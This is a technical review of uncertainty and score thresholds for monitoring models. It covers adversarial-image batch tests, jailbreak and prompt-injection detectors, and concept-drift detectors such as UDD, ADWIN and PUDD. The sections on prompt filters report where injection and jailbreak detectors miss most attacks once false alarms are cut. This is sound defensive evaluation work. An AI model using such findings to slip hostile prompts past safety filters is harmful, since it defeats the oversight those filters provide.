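The threshold comes from a permutation test. The monitor mixes the reference images with the batch, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates T. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the recalculated values. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the original division is equivalent to a random one, so its T exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This guarantee relies on exchangeability, as in conformal prediction, but the monitor calculates a new threshold for every batch.

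Zhou and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using batches of 50 images and a standard attack limited to four steps per pixel. SAMMD, an older test, mainly compares the average features of the two sets. A miss means accepting a batch that contains attacked images.

| Test | False alarm rate | Miss rate, all images attacked | Miss rate, 40% attacked | Miss rate, 20% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
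| USAD, both statistics | 3.8% | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 6.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 22.2% |
| Covariance discrepancy alone | 5.6% | 0.4% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| SAMMD | 4.0% | 17.2% | 80.4% | 94.8% |

When every image was attacked, USAD caught nearly all batches of ten images, while SAMMD caught 29%. In mixed batches, variance discrepancy worked better alone than in combination with covariance discrepancy. Against attackers who knew the test, the combination worked better, catching 82% of batches of ten, compared with 19% for variance discrepancy alone and 39% for covariance discrepancy alone. In another experiment with such attackers, however, USAD caught only 45% of batches of 50.

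### A harmless shift and a diluted attack

The permutation test detects any difference that affects its statistics, including harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and covariance discrepancy flagged 7.8%, both more than the intended 5%.

Zhou and colleagues then raised each threshold until it flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. Variance discrepancy still caught 99.93% of the attacked batches, and covariance discrepancy caught 99.57%. So a designer who has clean images from the new conditions can correct the false alarm rate while missing almost no additional attacks, at least for a shift this mild. They tested only one standard attack, applied to every image in a batch of 50, and evaluated the two statistics separately rather than the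 full USAD score.

Pooling works because it combines many weak signals. With a stronger attack on 10% of the images, USAD caught 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 2% of the images attacked, it caught 5% and 11% of these batches, respectively. A batch of 50 with one attacked image was therefore about as likely to raise an alarm as a batch with none.

Larger batches help less and less if the reference set stays the same size. With n reference images and m images in the batch, the reliability of the comparison depends on

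effective sample size = n × m / (n + m)

With 100 clean reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. If the share of attacked images halves, a monitor needs about four times the effective sample size to keep the same miss rate. Monitoring for rare attacks therefore requires many more reference images as well as larger batches.

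Pooling also delays the alarm until the batch is full and doesn't identify the attacked images. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank images by their contribution to the score, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole. Pooling therefore suits a service that can slow down or inspect suspicious traffic better than a car that must decide whether to trust the current frame.

### Prompt filters and real users

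Attackers target language models with hostile prompts rather than altered pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that diverts a model from its task. An indirect injection reaches the model inside material it is processing, such as an email or a web page.

Many systems filter adversarial images and hostile prompts using a score from a separate detector built to recognise attacks, rather than the main model's uncertainty about its answer. The threshold rule is the same, with harmless prompts as the calibration set.

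In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over to real users. They combined five detectors with four language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal activity, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. For each combination, they set a 95th-percentile threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions.

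On harmless prompts from real users, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. It averaged about 16% and was 30% at most. The rate also exceeded 5% in 19 combinations on a second collection of real prompts.

The small calibration set explains only part of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%. They also calibrated one detector, MTK, on an equally small set of real prompts, and its false alarm rate was lower than with Dolly. MTK and one other detector had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably made the whole collection look unusually safe, much as if they had been calibrated on their training data.

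New thresholds based on real users' prompts brought false alarms much closer to the 5% target, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. For MTK on Llama-2, the average miss rate over 12 families of jailbreaks rose from 3.5% to 43%. The original miss rate was low partly because MTK was also flagging 24% of harmless prompts. With a 1% false-alarm target, every detector based on internal activity missed at least 58% of attacks on average, although some had an average AUROC above 0.9.

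Small changes in the threshold could greatly change the share of attacks caught. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms among 500 harmless prompts. Nearly all the attacks scored just below the first threshold, so the whole curve of detection rate against false alarm rate would be much more informative than the miss rate at one setting.

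*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates injection detectors at a 1% false alarm rate. It chooses each threshold on the same harmless data it uses for the evaluation, which it notes is another source of optimism in the results, because a deployed filter needs its threshold in advance.

When attacks are rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that 89% of one detector's alarms would be real if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were.

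### A misplaced threshold or an uninformative score

A filter can miss attacks because its threshold is poorly set or because its score doesn't separate attacks from harmless inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found evidence of both problems in detectors of indirect prompt injection.

The study used three released detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2). It also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, with its probability of answering "yes, this is an injection" as the score. Biswas set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on 399 harmless prompts, then applied it to documents. The attacks in the table are 150 documents with an instruction that changes the model's behaviour without adding harmful content.

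For the three released detectors, Biswas also reset the threshold to allow 1% false alarms on the harmless documents themselves.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate on documents, original threshold | Miss rate, original threshold | Miss rate, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.42 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 0.63 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 0.59 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
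| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.91 | 0.1% | 80.5% | – |

ProtectAI-v2 had both problems, a badly set threshold and a weak score. Its original threshold was far too low for documents, and it flagged 40% of the harmless ones but only 31% of the attacks. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms made it miss nearly all the attacks. A random score with a 1% false alarm rate would miss 99% of them, so all three released detectors were close to useless on these attacks once their false alarms were reduced.

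Biswas thinks this happens because the detectors respond to harmful wording rather than to injected instructions. The results for a second group of injections, which contained scams or misinformation, fit this explanation. After the reset, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68% of these, compared with 96% of the others. ProtectAI-v2 still missed 98%.

Sending borderline cases to a person would not help much either, because the missed attacks scored, on average, well below the detectors' thresholds. Biswas found that their average attack probability was roughly 0.1% to 0.7%, while the thresholds were between 0.4% and 2.8%. Every missed attack must score below the threshold, but these averages were lower by a factor of two to thirty.

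The judge's score was much better at separating attacks from harmless documents, yet it missed 80.5% of the attacks at the original threshold. The false alarm rate was only 0.1%, so that threshold was evidently too strict for documents. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure, but the score itself also seems to be at fault. If the scores for attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.91 would mean a miss rate of about 67% at 1% false alarms and 40% at 5%. Moving the threshold would help, but a low miss rate at 1% false alarms would probably also require a better score.

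The harmless shift to CIFAR-10.1 is a clearer example of a misplaced threshold, since USAD's statistics caught almost every attacked batch after the correction. By contrast, no high-percentile threshold can make the softmax scores in Kalita and Singh's experiment work against the strongest attack.

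## Average uncertainty as a drift signal in unlabelled data streams

A model that inspects products in a factory can become less accurate without any single input looking strange, because sensors age, machines wear and raw materials change. Tracking its error rate requires a steady supply of correct answers, which often means paying people to check products by hand. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) proposes tracking the model's average uncertainty instead.

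Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD) computes a dropout score for every item in a stream. For a classifier, the score is the entropy of the average prediction over 50 runs. For a network that predicts a number, it is the variance over 100 runs. UDD passes the scores to ADWIN (adaptive windowing), an algorithm that detects changes in an average. When ADWIN detects a change, the operator obtains labels for the most recent items and retrains the model on these and the original training data.

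### How ADWIN detects a change

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN. It keeps a window of recent values and, as new ones arrive, looks for a way to split the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of values in the two parts, and n their total. ADWIN reports a change if the averages differ by more than

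limit = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

ADWIN then discards the older part. If the values are independent and lie between 0 and 1, the probability of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than twice the limit, ADWIN detects the change with probability at least 1 − δ. Bifet and Gavaldà's *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* gives the formula with m twice as large, which lowers the limit by 29%. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound on averages, supports only the higher limit.

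The window grows while the average is stable, so ADWIN becomes more sensitive. With δ = 0.002 and two equal halves, the limit is 0.17 for a window of 1,000 scores, 0.058 for 10,000 and 0.007 for a million. ADWIN can therefore detect a rise in average uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.26 with 5,000 scores from before the rise and 5,000 from after it. After a stable period of 100,000 scores, about 2,700 new ones are enough to detect the same rise.

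This threshold applies to a difference between two averages, whereas a percentile threshold applies to single scores. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025), which is about recognising human activities, uses dropout with a percentile threshold, set at the 99th percentile of the variances on validation data.

A percentile threshold detects a few highly uncertain inputs sooner, while ADWIN detects a small rise in uncertainty across the stream sooner. Suppose normal scores average 0.20, their 95th percentile is 0.50, and ADWIN's window holds 5,000 older and 5,000 newer scores. If ten of the newer inputs are completely unfamiliar and score 0.95, the percentile monitor flags all ten, but the newer average rises by only 0.0015, so ADWIN doesn't react. If every newer score rises by 0.06 instead, ADWIN raises an alarm. The percentile monitor flags only the inputs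 that would have scored above 0.44 before, and these look like ordinary false alarms unless someone also counts them.

### Uncertainty Drift Detection on twelve streams

Baier and colleagues trained each model on the first 5% of a stream and used the next 10% to tune ADWIN's sensitivity parameter, δ, aiming for exactly one detected drift. If the initial setting found none, they used δ = 0.002. In ADWIN, δ is a false alarm probability, so a smaller value requires a larger difference in averages to signal a change. They instead describe it as the smallest difference that counts as a change. Tuning δ to produce one alarm doesn't control the false alarm rate, because the validation data may contain no drift or several.

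Baier and colleagues first tested UDD on two artificial streams with known changes. Some changes affected the right answers, while others affected only the inputs and required no retraining. UDD detected every change in the answers and raised no false alarms, with average delays of 133 and 247 items. KSWIN, which tests each input feature separately, had shorter delays of 66 and 50 items but raised 17 and 11 false alarms. The researchers changed the answers by altering the distribution of input features, so this test doesn't show how the detectors perform when only the answers change.

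The other ten streams contained real data. Nobody knows exactly when most of them drifted, so Baier and colleagues measured how well the model predicted. They compared UDD with a model that was never retrained and with three ways of choosing the same number of retraining times: at random, at even intervals, and at KSWIN's strongest alarms. Each retraining used new labels for 1% of the stream. They also ran ADWIN on the model's actual errors, which requires a label for every item.

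The table gives the results for the eight classification streams. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, so higher is better.

| Stream | Retrainings | Never retrained | Even intervals | KSWIN | UDD | ADWIN on errors (retrainings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt changes | 9 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.497 (9) |
| Insects, gradual change | 4 | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.242 | 0.251 (3) |
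| Insects, gradual and abrupt | 22 | 0.292 | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.522 | 0.516 (23) |
| Insects, recurring change | 10 | 0.114 | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.239 (13) |
| Network attacks | 20 | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.964 | 0.984 (61) |
| Gas sensors | 39 | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.484 | 0.480 (49) |
| Electricity prices | 13 | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.471 (45) |
| Rialto Bridge images | 14 | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.600 (116) |

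UDD performed better than retraining at even intervals on every stream, and close to a detector that needs every label. But most of the benefit came from retraining itself. Averaged over the eight streams, retraining at even intervals raised the coefficient by 0.14, and using UDD to choose when to retrain added another 0.04.

Retraining helped much more on one of the two regression streams than on the other. On hourly bicycle rentals, UDD's five retrainings cut the typical error from 171 to 130, while retraining at even intervals cut it to 145. On air quality, UDD's 14 retrainings reduced the error only from 1.170 to 1.151, and every other retraining strategy did worse than never retraining. Even with all the labels, ADWIN raised the error to 1.387.

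### Does better uncertainty give better drift detection?

Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, gave ADWIN five different uncertainty scores on seven of the same real streams, leaving out the network attacks. All five used entropy, but the predictions came from different sources:

- a single ordinary network
- 100 dropout runs
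- an ensemble of three networks
- SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights that a network passes through during training and draws 100 sets of weights from it
- ASH, which removes the weakest 60% of activations in a late layer

After retraining, all five methods had an average Matthews correlation coefficient between 0.417 and 0.426 over the seven streams. The ensemble had the lowest average, although it took more than twice as long to run as the single network, which averaged 0.423. SWAG had the highest average, but its results varied by stream. It did much better than the other methods on two streams and much worse on another.

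SWAG's probabilities were also much better calibrated, meaning they matched the actual frequency of correct answers more closely. This made no clear difference to the results, although Winter and colleagues had expected it to help. One likely reason is that ADWIN responds only to changes. If a network is always overconfident by the same amount, its average uncertainty is too low both before and after a drift, so the difference between the two stays the same.

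The experiment also casts some doubt on UDD's advantage over retraining at even intervals. With the same number of retrainings, choosing the times from SWAG's scores worked better than even intervals on three streams, worse on two and about equally well on the other two.

The type of model may matter more than the score. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector based on disagreement within 100-member ensembles. The detector divides each batch of new data in two and trains a copy of the ensemble on each half, using the opposite of the ensemble's own predictions as labels. It then checks whether members disagree more in one copy than in the other.

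This worked fairly well for small neural networks and poorly for decision trees, which are popular for streams of tabular data. On one artificial stream with five abrupt changes, the neural networks took an average of 490 items to detect a change and raised no false alarms. The trees took 2,000 items and raised 18 false alarms. ADWIN, which used the true errors, took 360 items and raised three. Sá Neves and colleagues suggest that the trees learn mainly by adding branches, so a small batch can't change them enough for their disagreement to be informative.

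### An uncertainty index that needs labels

PUDD is a drift detector that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*. Despite the similar name, it solves a different problem from UDD. Its prediction-uncertainty index is

index = 1 − probability that the model gave to the true class

Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B a probability of 0.1. The index is 0.1 if the true label is A and 0.9 if it is B. PUDD therefore needs the true label of every item, as error-based detectors do, but it is designed to get more information from each label.

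PUDD divides the stream into chunks, usually of 1,000 items, and tries every boundary between chunks since the last alarm as a possible time of change. For each boundary, it sorts the right answers into bins by their index and puts all the wrong answers in one further bin. It then compares the counts before and after the boundary with a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

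The expected counts are those that would occur if both periods had the same proportions. In the following invented example, the error rate stays at 10%, but the model's confidence in many correct answers falls.

| Period | Right, index below 0.1 | Right, index 0.1 or higher | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older 1,000 items | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Newer 1,000 items | 700 | 200 | 100 |

Here χ² is 40, and the probability of a value this large by chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A detector that used only the error rate would find no change. If the drift continues and these doubtful answers become wrong, PUDD will have given an early warning.

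Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about this. First, if two periods have identical histograms of the index, and the bins separate right answers from wrong ones, then the periods have the same error rate, because the error rate is the share of items in the bins for wrong answers. Second, periods with equal error rates can have different histograms, as in the example.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate. That holds for the information in the index, but a test based on it can be less sensitive when the sample is limited. For example, the error rate might rise from 10% to 13% between two periods of 1,000 items, while the right answers keep the same proportions across five bins. A chi-squared test on right and wrong answers alone would give a p-value of 0.036, while PUDD's test would give 0.49 because it allows for chance variation in all six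 bins.

PUDD raises an alarm if the smallest p-value over all boundaries is below a chosen level. Lu and colleagues tried levels of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, but they don't correct for the number of boundaries. With 50 boundaries and a level of 0.001, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 5% each time PUDD checks the stream. With a level of 0.1, there is no useful upper limit on that chance.

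The strictest level usually worked best in the experiments, which compared PUDD with seven established detectors on eight data sets, using three types of classifier. PUDD led to the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 cases when the models learned continuously, and in 15 of 24 when they retrained only after an alarm. These counts favour PUDD because they use the best of its three settings in each case.

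The margins were often small. For a neural network predicting electricity prices, PUDD's best accuracy with continuous learning was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% for the best rival. With retraining only after alarms, PUDD's best accuracy was 69.4%, below ADWIN's 69.7%. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence of early detection, because it depends on how well the retraining works as well as when it happens.

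### When the answers change and the inputs do not

UDD monitors for drift without labels, so it can't detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a model uses pressure readings to predict whether pumps will fail within a month. Each month it checks 1,000 pumps, 800 with low readings and 200 with high ones. It predicts a 5% probability of failure for the low group and 90% for the high group, and at first both figures are exactly right. The manufacturer then switches to a cheaper seal, and 40% of the pumps with low readings start to fail.

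| | Old seals | New seals |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty (1 − maximum probability) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Error rate | 6% | 34% |
| Average PUDD index, once the outcomes are known | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The model still predicts that pumps with low readings will survive, with the same confidence as before. The scores keep their old distribution, as with the lender's applicants after a recession, so ADWIN or any other test on them is no more likely to raise an alarm after the change than before it. Better uncertainty estimates or more data would not help.

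Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used 590,540 online card transactions to test three drift monitors. A simple model learned to detect fraud from the first 30 days of data, and the monitors tracked its outputs, inputs and uncertainty over five later periods. Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate but left the inputs unchanged. By the last period, the model's F1 score was 0.008, compared with 0.142 on the original labels. All three monitors gave exactly the same readings as they did with the original labels, and none detected the change in any period.

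*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) adapts statistical process control, a traditional method for monitoring factory output, to detect drift. Label-free detectors like this one can make better use of changes in the inputs or in a model's outputs, but they have the same limit. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) reports that CSDDM, another label-free detector, was less accurate at finding real concept drift than a detector that used labels.

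*Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the software tool DataEval, recommends the method for detecting changes in the relationship between inputs and answers, but also warns that it may miss drift if the model's confidence stays high. The recommendation makes sense only if the inputs change as well.

### How often real drift changes the inputs

Baier and colleagues accept the limit but assume that, in most real settings, the answers change only when the inputs also change. Their results are consistent with this. Retraining when UDD detected drift worked better than retraining at even intervals on all eight classification streams, which would be unlikely if the scores carried no information about drift.

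But these streams favour the assumption because the changes all affect the model's inputs. Temperature changes affected how the insects flew, and therefore what the sensors recorded. The gas sensors aged, and the weather and light changed around the Rialto Bridge. Fraud is a harder case because criminals have a reason to make their transactions look ordinary. A new seal inside a pump might also have no effect on the readings until the pump fails.

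Changes in the inputs don't always show up in the uncertainty either. In another experiment, Solozobov added increasing noise to three input features. The combined monitor detected this in all five periods, but mainly because one of its parts tested the inputs directly. If 1 means no change from the first month, the uncertainty signal was 0.717 in the first noisy period, compared with 0.722 without noise. In the last period it was 0.397, compared with 0.576.

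This slow response was partly justified. The noise hardly affected the model's F1 score in the first period (0.179, compared with 0.178 without noise) but lowered it from 0.142 to 0.123 in the last. Baier and colleagues argue that a drift detector should ignore changes that don't affect the model's performance. However, the signal varied between 0.576 and 0.722 even on the unaltered data, and only the last noisy period fell below that range. On its own, with a threshold that accepted all the unaltered periods, the uncertainty monitor would have caught only one of the five noisy periods.

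### Falling uncertainty and changing seasons

Drift can also make a model more confident. Suppose the pumps have their old seals, but a fault makes every sensor give a low reading. The model predicts that all 1,000 pumps will survive, but 220 fail. Its average uncertainty falls from 0.06 to 0.05. It would fall by the same amount if all the pumps really had low pressure and only 5% failed.

ADWIN responds to falls as well as rises, so it would eventually raise an alarm in both cases. With the formula above, it would need about 205,000 readings from before the fall and as many from after it. DataEval raises an alarm only if uncertainty is significantly higher, so it would not raise one for either the broken sensors or the healthy pumps.

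Rises and falls in the scores can also cancel out. If half the scores rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, the average stays the same, although a test that compares the whole distribution of scores might detect the change. Retraining can lower the average too, because the new model has learned from the recent inputs. Unless engineers empty ADWIN's window after each retraining, the new model's lower scores may trigger another alarm.

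Regular cycles cause real changes in average uncertainty that require no action. Suppose a camera takes 5,000 pictures each day and 5,000 each night, with average scores of 0.20 by day and 0.30 by night. The difference is well above ADWIN's limit of 0.058, so ADWIN would raise an alarm every dusk and dawn. It discards the older scores each time, so it keeps no record of the cycle. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days would avoid these alarms, but a similar comparison for a yearly cycle would require at least a year of scores.

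The Rialto Bridge images show how little such changes can matter. Winter and colleagues set δ to 10⁻²⁰ for this stream, which should make false alarms practically impossible if ADWIN's assumptions hold. Their five scores still triggered between 43 and 52 retrainings, which raised the Matthews coefficient by about 0.02 at most. Either the average changed with the light and weather, or successive images were too similar to meet ADWIN's assumption of independence. In both cases, the operator would have needed dozens of sets of labels for little benefit.

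Large samples make this worse because even tiny, harmless differences can become statistically significant. Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, tried to avoid this by running many small tests on each network unit's activity, with 500 images per test. When they inverted the colours of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 90% to 11% or less, and fewer than 1% of the units still passed. But only 60% to 77% of the units passed on digits without drift, so a designer would have to measure the normal pass rate before setting an alarm.

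### Checking a few labels

Since no uncertainty score can detect a change that affects only the correct answers, Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at regular intervals. This may need few labels. In the pump example, suppose an engineer follows up 50 randomly chosen pumps each month and raises an alarm if the model was wrong about eight or more. With the old seals and a 6% error rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% a month. With the new seals and a 34% error rate, the chance of missing the change is about 0.1%. Smaller changes need more labels, and the alarm can't come until the month is over and the outcomes are known.

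## Drift measured by how often the threshold is crossed

A monitor that compares each uncertainty score with a percentile threshold also provides a simple drift signal, the share of inputs that cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is exactly at the 95th percentile and the inputs are independent. Then 1,000 unchanged inputs produce 50 crossings on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9

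Eighty crossings are more than four standard deviations above the average. The chance of getting that many from unchanged data is about one in 30,000, so the data have almost certainly changed. But about 50 of the 80 crossings would probably have occurred anyway, so a single crossing is weak evidence of change.

With 999 calibration scores, chance variation in the calibration set raises the standard deviation from 6.9 to 9.7 crossings. Eighty crossings are still three standard deviations above 50, but 65 are only 1.5 above it and could easily be chance.

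Counting crossings works best when drift affects a minority of inputs. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is their 95th percentile, so 50 of 1,000 inputs are expected to cross it. If 3.2% of the inputs are replaced by new ones that score two standard deviations above the mean, crossings rise to 80, which is clear evidence of change, while the average score rises by only two standard errors. If every score instead rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, crossings rise to about 82, but the average rises by eight standard errors, so it is the better signal. Neither measure detects a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same.

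### Checking the count again and again

An engineer who examines 1,000 inputs once can keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% by raising an alarm only at 62 or more crossings. If the engineer repeats the test on 1,000 new inputs every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

This risk grows with every check, but more slowly when each check tests all the data collected so far, because successive checks then share most of their data. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams of random zeros and ones and calculated a lower bound on their average, with a 10% chance of error. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound at one sample size chosen in advance, but soon exceeded 10% when they checked it as the data arrived.

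One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks, for example 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. This limits false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, because it ignores how much data the checks share. With this halving scheme, the bound didn't become tighter as more data arrived.

Confidence sequences avoid most of this loss. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. For a lower bound Lₜ on a crossing rate r, the guarantee is

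P(Lₜ ≤ r for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the tolerated chance of error. The engineer can therefore check after every input without increasing the risk of a false alarm above δ.

A betting game shows how this is possible. Someone starts with one unit of money and bets that the crossing rate is above 5%. Each crossing multiplies the money by 1.6, and each input that doesn't cross multiplies it by 0.92/0.95. If the rate is really 5%, the average multiplier is

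0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 1

so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses to control false alarms at every sample size, limits the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. To get a confidence sequence, the engineer plays a similar game against every possible rate and keeps the rates against which the money has never reached 1/δ.

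If the crossing rate rises to 8% at the start of the game, the money reaches 20 units after about 400 inputs on average. Continuous checking requires a somewhat stricter test. At 1,000 inputs, reaching 20 units takes 70 crossings, whereas a single check requires 62. The game is fair only if earlier inputs don't help predict the next crossing, but in consecutive video frames they do.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

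More crossings mean that the inputs have changed, but the model may be handling them just as well as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore distinguish harmful shifts, which increase a chosen measure of error by more than a tolerated amount ε, from benign ones. Their test needs true labels, although these can arrive late. It calculates an upper bound U on the error rate for familiar data and a confidence-sequence lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm if

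Lₜ > U + ε

The chance that a benign shift ever triggers this alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This limit holds even if the data keep drifting.

How severe a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a network's performance. In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits altered in several ways. Only moving and distorting the whole digit consistently harmed performance, although this looked like the mildest change to a person.

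An average over the whole deployment responds slowly after a long stable period. If a model has a 5% error rate for 100,000 inputs and then an 8% rate, its overall average takes another 50,000 inputs to reach 6%. One solution is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them detects a change. This weakens the guarantee to an average time to false alarm of at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 steps, so the designer has to choose a much smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting harmful changes, with an expected delay that shrinks as the increase in error grows.

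### A second model that estimates the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model, the error estimator, which learns from labelled data to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. Tracking the average estimated error works badly if the estimates are too high or too low, but an estimator that gets the sizes wrong may still rank most inputs in roughly the right order. The method therefore tracks how many inputs have a high estimated error.

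The threshold comes from a grid search on labelled calibration data:

1. Choose a quantile of the true errors, at the median or higher. Inputs above it count as high-error.
2. Choose a quantile of the estimated errors, and flag the inputs above it.
3. Reject the pair of quantiles if 20% or more of the flagged inputs are not high-error.
4. Among the remaining pairs, keep the one that flags the largest share of high-error inputs.

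Unlike a threshold set at the 95th percentile, the resulting threshold may flag a large share of normal inputs. The aim is to find a group of inputs where large errors are common and then see whether that group grows.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the search on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed part of each training set so that the model would do badly on certain groups, then gradually brought those groups back in production. The error estimators were poor, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in errors that they explained) below 0.3. Even so, they flagged between 40% and 90% of high-error inputs. In production, false discoveries (flagged inputs whose true errors were not high) usually made up less than 25% of flagged inputs, although the share sometimes reached 40%.

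The alarm rule compares production with calibration. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of calibration inputs are high-error. The estimator flags 24% of all inputs, of which 20 percentage points are high-error and 4 are not. It misses the other 10 points of high-error inputs. Let F be the share of production inputs flagged so far. The more cautious of two rules raises an alarm if

F − 0.04 − wₜ − wₙ > 0.30 + wₙ + ε

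where wₜ is the margin of a confidence sequence for F, and wₙ allows for sampling error in the calibration set. The left side is a lower bound on the share of high-error inputs in production, and the right side is an upper bound on their share at calibration plus the tolerance.

This rule detects little because it compares the errors that the estimator finds in production with all the errors in calibration. The more sensitive rule replaces 0.30 with 0.20, the share that the estimator found in calibration. Rearranged, it becomes

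F > 0.24 + wₜ + 2wₙ + ε

This tests whether the crossing rate has risen. With 2,000 calibration inputs and a 5% chance of error, the standard formula gives a wₙ of about 0.03. Even after a very long time in production, when wₜ is close to zero, the flagged share would have to rise from 24% to about 30% to trigger an alarm.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that false discoveries make up no larger a share of production inputs than of calibration inputs, where their share is 4% in the example. Any further rise in the flagged share must then come from high-error inputs. A harmless shift can break this assumption. If the model starts receiving more inputs with high estimated uncertainty but low error, the flagged share rises and the alarm is false.

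Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held for only about half of their shifts. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. In the example, 2wₙ adds a margin of six points, so an excess that small would seldom cause a false alarm. A much larger calibration set would shrink the margin and make the same excess more likely to cause one.

Another weakness of the sensitive rule is that its guarantee covers only the high-error inputs that the estimator flags. These could rise from 20% to 28% of all inputs while the total share of high-error inputs stays at 30%, because the new errors are easier for the estimator to detect. The rule would then raise an alarm even though large errors had not become more common.

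### How well estimated errors worked

The experiments compared the sensitive rule with tracking the average estimated error. One set of tests used 7,273 artificial shifts in the four data sets above. Another used US census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model learned from one state's data for 2014 and then received data from the other states and from Puerto Rico for 2014 to 2018.

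| Test | Signal | Miss rate | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Flagged share | 17% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Average estimated error | 33% | 41% |
| Census data | Flagged share | 52% | 1.9% |
| Census data | Average estimated error | 99% | 19% |

The flagged share was clearly the better signal on the census data. The shifts began at input 3,300, and its alarms came at input 3,727 on average. It still missed more than half of the harmful shifts, but any rise in the model's error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been minor.

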